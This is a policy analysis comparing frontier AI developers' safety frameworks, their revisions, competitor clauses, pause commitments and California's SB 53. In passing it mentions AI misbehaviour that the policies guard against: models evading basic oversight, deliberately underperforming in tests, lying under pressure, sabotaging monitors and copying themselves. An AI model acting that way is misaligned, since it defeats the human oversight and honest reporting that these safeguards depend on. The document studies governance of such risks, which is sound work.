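OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and closely watches its behaviour, and on public release it adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools, and most other uses inside and outside the company. In August, OpenAI had required monitoring only for Astra and for certain work with models at least as capable as Sol. The broader practice comes close to a fixed minimum for tool use within OpenAI. But version 2 of the framework lists monitoring only as an example of a possible safeguard, so OpenAI could reduce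 it without violating the framework if it judged the remaining safeguards sufficient.

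## What do Google DeepMind and other developers treat as fixed?

Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, like Anthropic and OpenAI, fix their procedures more firmly than their safeguards. Google assesses every new frontier model before general release, but only recommends how well a developer should guard a dangerous model.

### Google's critical and tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) is the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google sets them by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

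| Capability | A model reaches the level when it | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (critical) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| The same weapons (tracked) | Helps such people enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe attacks | None given |
| Cyberattacks (critical) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
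| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None given |
| Acceleration of AI research (critical) | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
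| Automation of AI research (critical) | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for level 2+, which Google devised. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Its measures might include background checks and a response team on call 24 hours a day.

Google chose these security levels partly by weighing their "costs to innovation". It acknowledges that a state might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage, so it thinks stronger security is probably not worth those costs. It accepts substantial costs to innovation only for a model that can automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could soon use it to build something far more capable.

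Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, much like the buffer that the Carnegie Endowment suggested. When a model reaches one, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk seems acceptable, Google may simply move the alert threshold.

### "Will", "recommend" and "aim to"

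Google's strictest fixed minimum duty is to assess each new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment, even if the model looks harmless. However, Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, if its reviewers would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached one of the levels.

When a model reaches a tracked or critical capability level, Google says it "will" develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk, adding a safety case if the level is critical. It releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds that risk acceptable. The order of these steps is fixed, but Google judges how much risk is acceptable. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google may count it in a model's favour that other companies already offer similar models with weaker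 safeguards. For AI research and misalignment risks, it does not list that factor for releases, and it also requires approval for high-risk uses inside the company.

The security levels are weaker commitments than fixed minimums. Google "recommends" them to the whole field, but may proceed with less if it judges its own security adequate, for example because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

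The weakest wording applies to the most serious case, where a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. In that case, Google says only that it will "aim to" share relevant information with governments.

Google lists conditions for continuing development, which implies that it would stop if they were not met, though it does not say so outright. METR counts this as a condition for halting. Version 3.0 introduced the list with "for example". Google has since removed those words, so the conditions now read more like requirements. But safeguards against misuse are a condition only of external deployment, so security is the main condition on further development, and Google's own assessment is enough to satisfy it.

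Google also never identifies the "governance function", so it is unclear who in the company decides. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls its governance section "thin". The section is a single paragraph and names no office that an outsider could hold responsible, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI name their chief executives.

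Google has sometimes done more than it promised. On 30 September 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In October it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), although its framework does not commit it to publishing a report on each model. The report covers critical and tracked levels, independent testing, and whether the model deliberately underperformed.

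### Meta: stopping according to outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in force since April 2026, starts from the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta describes "threat scenarios", such as a small group of people with modest skills carrying out the complex laboratory work behind a biological weapon. It then tests whether a model could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. Two of the outcomes are failures of oversight, in which Meta could no longer evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it afterwards.

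Meta's strictest fixed minimum duty is to publish a "preparedness report" explaining the risks, test results and safeguards with each general release of a new frontier model. Meta's definition of a frontier model includes an absolute figure, 10^26 computing operations in training. A model above that figure stays covered when better ones arrive, unlike under the Seoul definition.

A model reaches Meta's "high" level if deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta may then deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. The "critical" level applies if continued development alone could contribute to a scenario. It also applies if deployment would make an otherwise impossible scenario possible and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Development may then continue only once safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated".

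In April, Meta changed its label for the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", but the rules changed less than the new label suggests. The old policy, as METR quotes it, let development resume once Meta had identified adequate mitigations. The new one also requires Meta to put them in place and check that they work. It also covers models that contribute substantially to a scenario, while the old one covered only models that uniquely enabled it. However, Meta's summary table now lets development proceed if risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the rule in the text.

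Some of Meta's triggers are unusually specific. Its cybersecurity tests start with simple hacking exercises, and a model gets ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category counts as moderate risk or lower. One that scores 75% or more in any category counts provisionally as high risk, and Meta will not deploy it before completing harder tests, such as having it break into a defended network. This resembles the presumption of breach in rights law, since missing evidence counts against the model.

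In Meta's example for biology, a model above the moderate level must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions. The minimum drops to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round the model's safeguards. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and may raise them for more dangerous models.

Meta's policy also contains the clearest case of a duty that depends on the developer's resources. At the critical level, Meta will protect a model's weights from theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The high level has no such qualification, so cost can limit security only for the most dangerous models. Unlike a state that cites scarce resources under human rights law, Meta does not have to prove that it did all it could. The clause can also reduce Meta's duty, but does not increase it as Meta grows richer. Google's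 references to innovation costs are different because they concern what is worthwhile for the whole field, not what one developer can afford.

### xAI: two numbers that disappeared

For a while xAI had something close to a numerical floor. Its framework dated 30 December (xAI, 2025) set two limits for deploying any system. The system had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Both limits applied regardless of a model's capabilities or what rivals did, although xAI could make exceptions for vetted users and for information that was easy to find.

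The limits were flawed. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed the MASK limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version with the same limit, objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That is a little overstated, since developers partly rely on models to report honestly on their own work, but a model could pass and still be willing to sabotage its monitors. The limit on restricted questions was more relevant, but it came from an internal test that outsiders could not repeat. It also stayed the same as models improved, although answering one restricted question in 20 matters much more when the model can give expert advice. Fixed numerical limits like these need to be combined with duties that increase with the hazard.

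xAI removed both numbers instead of adding to them. Under the version xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, the company "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable. The wording is almost identical to a passage that METR quotes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is broader than the old limits because it covers development as well as deployment. But xAI refers to "risk tiers" without describing them, so nobody outside the company can tell what it would find unacceptable.

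xAI's strictest remaining fixed minimum duties are to evaluate models before public release and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. If xAI judges a risk unacceptable, it must take "appropriate measures" before going ahead, but it says only that it "may" use the specific measures it lists, such as restricting features to trusted customers. It names no one as responsible for the decision.

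### Microsoft promises to pause, and some signatories have no policy

Microsoft makes a plainer promise in the version of its Frontier Governance Framework that METR compared in December 2025. It rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. A model rates high for weapons if, for example, it gives someone with a scientific education meaningful help with a known threat. Microsoft must then apply safeguards that bring the risk back to medium. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices can address it.

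This pause goes further than OpenAI's halt in one respect, because the company cannot end it just by specifying a standard. Like OpenAI, the company itself decides when its rule applies. Microsoft's fixed minimum duty is to make a serious effort to bring out its models' full abilities in testing, using resources comparable to those an attacker might have.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot adequately mitigate, but METR does not list Amazon among the companies that set conditions for halting development. Amazon could therefore keep working on a model too dangerous to release, though it would have to add security against theft.

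Several signatories of the Seoul commitments had published no safety framework by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, listed the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, and also Mistral AI, as having none. Zhipu and Mistral were original signatories and had missed the deadline for publishing one, though this fixed minimum duty requires only that a developer publish a document.

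### What the twelve policies share

METR compared policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set out when or how often to run tests.

Only seven policies include a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, making it the least common of METR's nine elements. This gap is serious because a developer's other duties depend on its test results.

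The counts show whether an element is present, not how strong it is. Nvidia and G42 both count as having conditions for halting development, but Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", while G42 has a rule that requires a pause. Magic has an unusual rule that requires it to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready, even if it has found no danger.

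Four of the twelve developers in METR's comparison (Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) have since changed their policies. Eight policies may still include conditions for halting development, but from a different set of companies. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause training if its security was inadequate. xAI's June policy includes a condition for halting development for the first time, at least by METR's generous standard.

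The table covers the developers whose policies this section and the previous two examine. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon are based on the policy versions METR compared.

| Developer | Strictest fixed minimum duty | What scales, and with what | Is a halt promised? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Safeguards, with capability | No, but it may choose to pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval in some cases |
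| OpenAI | Run automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release | Safeguards, with capability | Yes, at Critical, until it has specified a standard | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule |
| Google | Assess each new frontier model before its first general release | Safeguards and security, with capability and partly with rivals' precautions | Only by implication | An unnamed "governance function" |
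| Meta | Publish a report with each general release of a new frontier model | Safeguards, with the model's contribution to catastrophic outcomes; security at the critical level also depends on what is commercially practicable | Yes, at critical, until safeguards reduce the risk | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | Evaluate models before public release and reassess risks every year | Safeguards, with the level of risk xAI finds | Yes, if xAI finds the risk unacceptable | Nobody named |
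| Microsoft | Test models with serious efforts to bring out their full abilities | Safeguards, with the capability's risk level | Yes, for development and deployment | Microsoft, by its own assessment |
| Amazon | Retest deployed models before major upgrades to their capabilities | Safeguards and security, with capability | For deployment only | Amazon, by its own assessment |

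## May a developer lower its commitments when it revises them or when a rival ignores them?

A developer can lower almost any of its voluntary commitments by rewriting the policy that contains it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

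Deciding when a developer should lower its commitments is harder. Non-retrogression, the presumption in rights law against deliberately lowering protection, suggests some tests: whether the change was deliberate, and whether the company justified it and weighed the alternatives. What the public got in exchange is also relevant.

### What the revisions changed

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the one in OpenAI's 2025 framework both record movement in two directions.

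| Revision | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | General requirements replaced set test procedures; full assessments came due after six months of improvements to a trained model instead of three | New threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests before building models at the current level | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
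| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped as a tracked category; nuclear and radiological dangers moved to research only | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No more implied promise to pause; stronger future security became a recommendation to the industry | Risk Reports and a public Roadmap |
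| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Fewer staff had to receive unredacted Risk Reports | The trust gained power to request external reviews and approve reviewers; Anthropic had to disclose redactions |

Anthropic mostly loosened its promises about testing and safeguards while adding duties to report and explain. The 2024 revision is typical. The first version of the policy specified 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities in tests, and a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the danger level. The revision instead required Anthropic to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally the effects of further progress.

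Anthropic had decent reasons for the changes. It found that specific methods went out of date, that the science could not support a precise buffer, and that testing every three months left staff too little time to improve the tests. But while an outsider with the right records could have checked whether Anthropic had spent 1% of its compute, whether it has matched an attacker's likely efforts is a matter of opinion.

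The 2024 revision also weakened a trigger for stricter safeguards. Previously, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have required them automatically. After the revision, such a model required more testing and faster preparation instead, because Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level first set, did not warrant the stricter safeguards.

The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons threats behind the standard involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared way to bypass the safeguards than from theft. It added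 that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning is reasonable but incomplete, because one thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the same month that it put the standard into effect.

### The dropped promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, interpreted this wording as implying that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The February version removed the wording.

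The change was plainly deliberate, but it is less clear that it was a step backwards under rights law. Non-retrogression protects a level already reached, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards while withdrawing a promise about future ones. Still, the promise gave people some protection. Williams and Freund point out that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more embarrassing, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it conceded that the risk was unacceptable and then defended the release.

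Anthropic's main justification was its fear that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. This is a collective-action problem, because each company's restraint achieves little unless others join in. But Anthropic also conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that "this situation has not yet arisen". The UN Committee accepts a cut only if any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm rights more, which is difficult to show for a situation that has not happened. In Anthropic's favour, a company that waits to revise a rule until the rule is about to stop it will do so under the greatest pressure.

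The second justification concerned incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have meant expensive safeguards or a pause. One piece of evidence on this is Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, which did not oblige it to stop. Anthropic may have been more candid because the announcement had lighter consequences, but those lighter consequences also make the announcement less useful as protection.

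Williams and Freund consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, kept it and used an exception to avoid pausing, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Anthropic had other options, some of which they suggest. It could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. It could also have kept a time-limited pause, long enough to warn others without giving up its position.

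Anthropic gave a fair amount in exchange. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, as Anthropic now does in its Risk Reports. The Roadmap replaced vague standards for the distant future with near-term goals. But these additions largely depend on Anthropic's own reporting. The change also has no end date, whereas the Committee expects a cut to last only as long as necessary.

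Williams and Freund also criticised Anthropic for not correcting people who had thought the pause was binding, and who then lost trust in its remaining promises. They worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argued that if the problem really was collective action, Anthropic was campaigning for regulation less than its own argument required. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they ended up more favourable, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and the old promise had always had an exception. Above all, they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to keep a commitment it would not follow.

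*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar argument about OpenAI's old promise that independent third parties would audit its test results. It says OpenAI had ignored the promise, so the weaker 2025 wording was "more honest". But if honesty is enough to justify a revision, a company can justify deleting a promise by breaking it or by making clear that it would.

The February change therefore does well on openness, reasonably well on what Anthropic offered in return, and badly on necessity. One of the reasons for the favourable verdict is also weaker now, because Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models that November although no rule required it to. Anthropic was evidently more able to pause, at least for a while, than its critics had assumed or its own policy had implied.

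One part of the February revision would fail the test outright. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological dangers from its policy, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had not made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy, but they guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. Under a presumption against lowering protection, the lack of an explanation counts against the developer that made the change. Less than six months after the revision, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

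### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework was also deliberate. The 2023 version barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored "high" on persuasion after safeguards, but since April 2025 no persuasion score can block a release.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The first reason is partly circular, because OpenAI introduced its five criteria for tracked categories in the same revision in which it used them to remove persuasion. Under OpenAI's definition, a propaganda campaign that swung an election could do lasting damage without causing enough deaths or economic loss to count as severe.

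OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers into its new research categories, where it promised to keep developing tests. It could have done the same with persuasion, but it removed persuasion from the framework altogether. Google, by contrast, later kept an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

In exchange, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) pointed to the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. These measures are useful, but not all of them were new. OpenAI described the investigations as "ongoing" and already had rules against political manipulation. The measures mostly constrain how people use a model, so they do not replace a test that could have stopped its release.

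The LessWrong critique nevertheless supported the removal, though it expressed some concern about manipulation and deception. OpenAI may well be right that persuasion belongs elsewhere. But a state that defended a cut this way would probably lose, because it would have given up a protection, passed over a milder option, and offered in return mainly what people already had.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

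A competitor clause lets a developer's commitments change without a revision. Anthropic has had one from the start, and it has grown.

In 2023, Anthropic's policy said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself could help with the defence. The second version's condition was much easier to meet. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer, even through ordinary carelessness, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

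Before the 2026 policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if its rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower level and promises to raise it in certain circumstances. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that passes Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

| Clause | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
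| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their overall protection, delaying as needed |
| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows a significant improvement that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
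| OpenAI, when a rival is careless | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, on three conditions |

In its first clause, Anthropic in effect promises to use its lead for safety, which is a good use of one. But the clauses leave a large gap. If Anthropic is in a close race and even one rival is careless, neither of the clauses that can force a delay applies. Anthropic describes this situation in its collective-action argument, and it is probably the most likely one. Since April 2026, Anthropic has said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses do not cover, but it has not committed to pausing in those cases.

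The November announcement arguably meets half of the condition in the first clause, because Anthropic based it partly on models it expected to build. The other half requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, which would be hard to get about OpenAI.

Lack of information is a problem for the second clause too. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether a clause applies. A rival that adopted the same clause would have trouble applying it to Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted so much from METR's study of its progress. Clauses like these can produce mutual restraint only if companies let each other, or a third party they all trust, see what they are doing.

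OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if it stays more protective than the careless developer and shares information to prove it. The last condition would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. It would do much less to limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a company with no such clause. If a rival's filter blocked 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 95%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent that drop, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

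A rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when the three conditions are not met. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the ordinary factors it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and their safeguards. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient even if OpenAI never announced an adjustment.

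### Does it help if the careful developer carries on?

The case for these clauses, and for dropping the pause, depends on how total risk changes when a careful developer stops. Suppose a careful developer's models add 1 unit of risk and a careless rival's add 4. These numbers are invented, and real risks may not simply add together.

The total risk is 4 units if the careful developer stops and 5 if it continues without affecting the rival. Continuing therefore increases the total risk, even though the careful developer is responsible for only a fifth of it.

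The argument needs another premise, which is that the careful developer's presence makes its rival safer. Let *r* be the amount by which it cuts the rival's risk, compared with what the rival would do if the careful developer had left:

total risk if it continues = 1 + (4 − *r*) = 5 − *r*

This is below 4 only if *r* is greater than 1, so the careful developer has to cut its rival's risk by more than 25%. With three careless rivals of the same size, it would need to cut each one's risk by only a little over 8%, so wide influence helps its case. But the requirement rises with the developer's own risk. If its models added 2 units instead of 1, it would have to cut a single rival's risk by more than half.

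The careful developer's presence can also increase the rival's risk. Suppose its example removes 1.5 units of that risk, but competition from it makes the rival hurry, which adds 1 unit. The total is 1 + 4 − 1.5 + 1, or 4.5, so stopping would still have been better.

Amodei defended the premise in his November 2026 essay, calling it a "Race to the Top". He argued that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that its detailed accounts of risk help the public supervise the industry, and that good practices attract staff, which gives rivals a reason to copy them. His evidence is mainly about recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. This evidence is first-hand, but Amodei has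 a strong stake in the conclusion. It also concerns only rivals' interest in a practice, which may be only loosely related to how dangerous their models are.

The evidence that companies copy each other is better. Eleven others adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and legislators have since used such frameworks as a foundation for regulation. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria, so a company evidently does not have to be the most cautious to have influence. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI said it would match the commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

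None of this measures *r*. The practices that spread most easily are documents and procedures, and a rival can publish a framework without becoming 25% safer. Rivals can also copy a weakened commitment, as Williams and Freund feared they would when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

The evidence on whether a leading developer speeds up the field is no more exact, but Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front.

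That concession matters because a developer rarely has to choose between continuing at full speed and closing down. Suppose slowing down halves the careful developer's own risk to 0.5 but reduces its influence from 1.5 to 1.2. Total risk falls from 3.5 to 3.3, so an *r* large enough to justify staying in the industry may not justify refusing to pause. Anthropic feared that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has lost its place among the leading developers because of one. A year-long pause, which nobody has tried, might have a different effect.

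The collective-action argument therefore gives a plausible reason for a careful company to exist, and a much weaker one for it to keep pace with careless rivals. It best supports a third option, in which everyone slows down together. In the first example, if both developers halved their risk, the total would be 2.5, which the careful developer could not achieve by stopping alone.

### Proposals to slow down together

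Anthropic's leaders have moved towards that option during 2026. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory testing for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control. This partly answered Williams and Freund's complaint about Anthropic's lobbying, although Axios expected it to revive accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

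*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of others. This order makes sense because the evaluators could supply the information that Anthropic's competitor clauses lack.

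Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting". He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to advance alignment.

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. Anthropic also adopted a small version of the limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The commitment is close to a fixed minimum duty because it specifies a number and makes no exception for what rivals do, but Anthropic calls it an experiment. The wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

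In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off. On that assumption, waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei said could make a difference. Even these totals are upper limits, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model while it waits. Häggström is right about the size of the wait itself, but Anthropic did more by postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend that delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

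OpenAI takes a broadly similar position in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, which calls for collective action among developers combined with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founder Greg Brockman later made a more specific proposal. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, they want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. They left open where the threshold would be and how a developer would pass the check, and rivals are most likely to disagree on these points.

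### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking US antitrust law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, though each may decide to produce less on its own. Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

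Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a case filed on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly expressed support. They say slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

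Publicly supporting an idea falls short of agreeing to carry it out, and the four companies did not announce a common schedule. But the complaint shows why the second step of Amodei's plan is legally harder than the first. Unlike admitting evaluators, a shared cap on the rate of progress limits what a company makes. Anthropic's competitor clauses are somewhere in between. A company can publish on its own the conditions under which it will delay, but if all its rivals publish matching conditions and exchange the information needed to apply them, this starts to look like an agreement.

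Critics also distrust the request for a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when it proposed slowing down. A slowdown that keeps the companies in the same order benefits the one in front, even if its concern is genuine.

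The plaintiffs object to a private agreement. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for AI regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. A public rule that bound every developer would resolve their objection, and a careful company would no longer have to fear stopping alone. But in September, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

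## Which minimum duties are now set by law or by agreement with governments?

California and the European Union impose fixed minimum duties on companies that train the most powerful AI models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A company cannot rewrite these duties as it can its own policy. But the laws mainly set what a developer must disclose and how quickly, and they let the developer decide much of what counts as safe. In September 2026, six companies also accepted four minimum duties in an agreement with the White House that has no legal force.

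### California's two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold by training an existing model further. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

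| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Publish basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
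| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Also make none about following the framework |
| Staff who work on these risks | Do not silence or punish them for reporting serious dangers or breaches | Also give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
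| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

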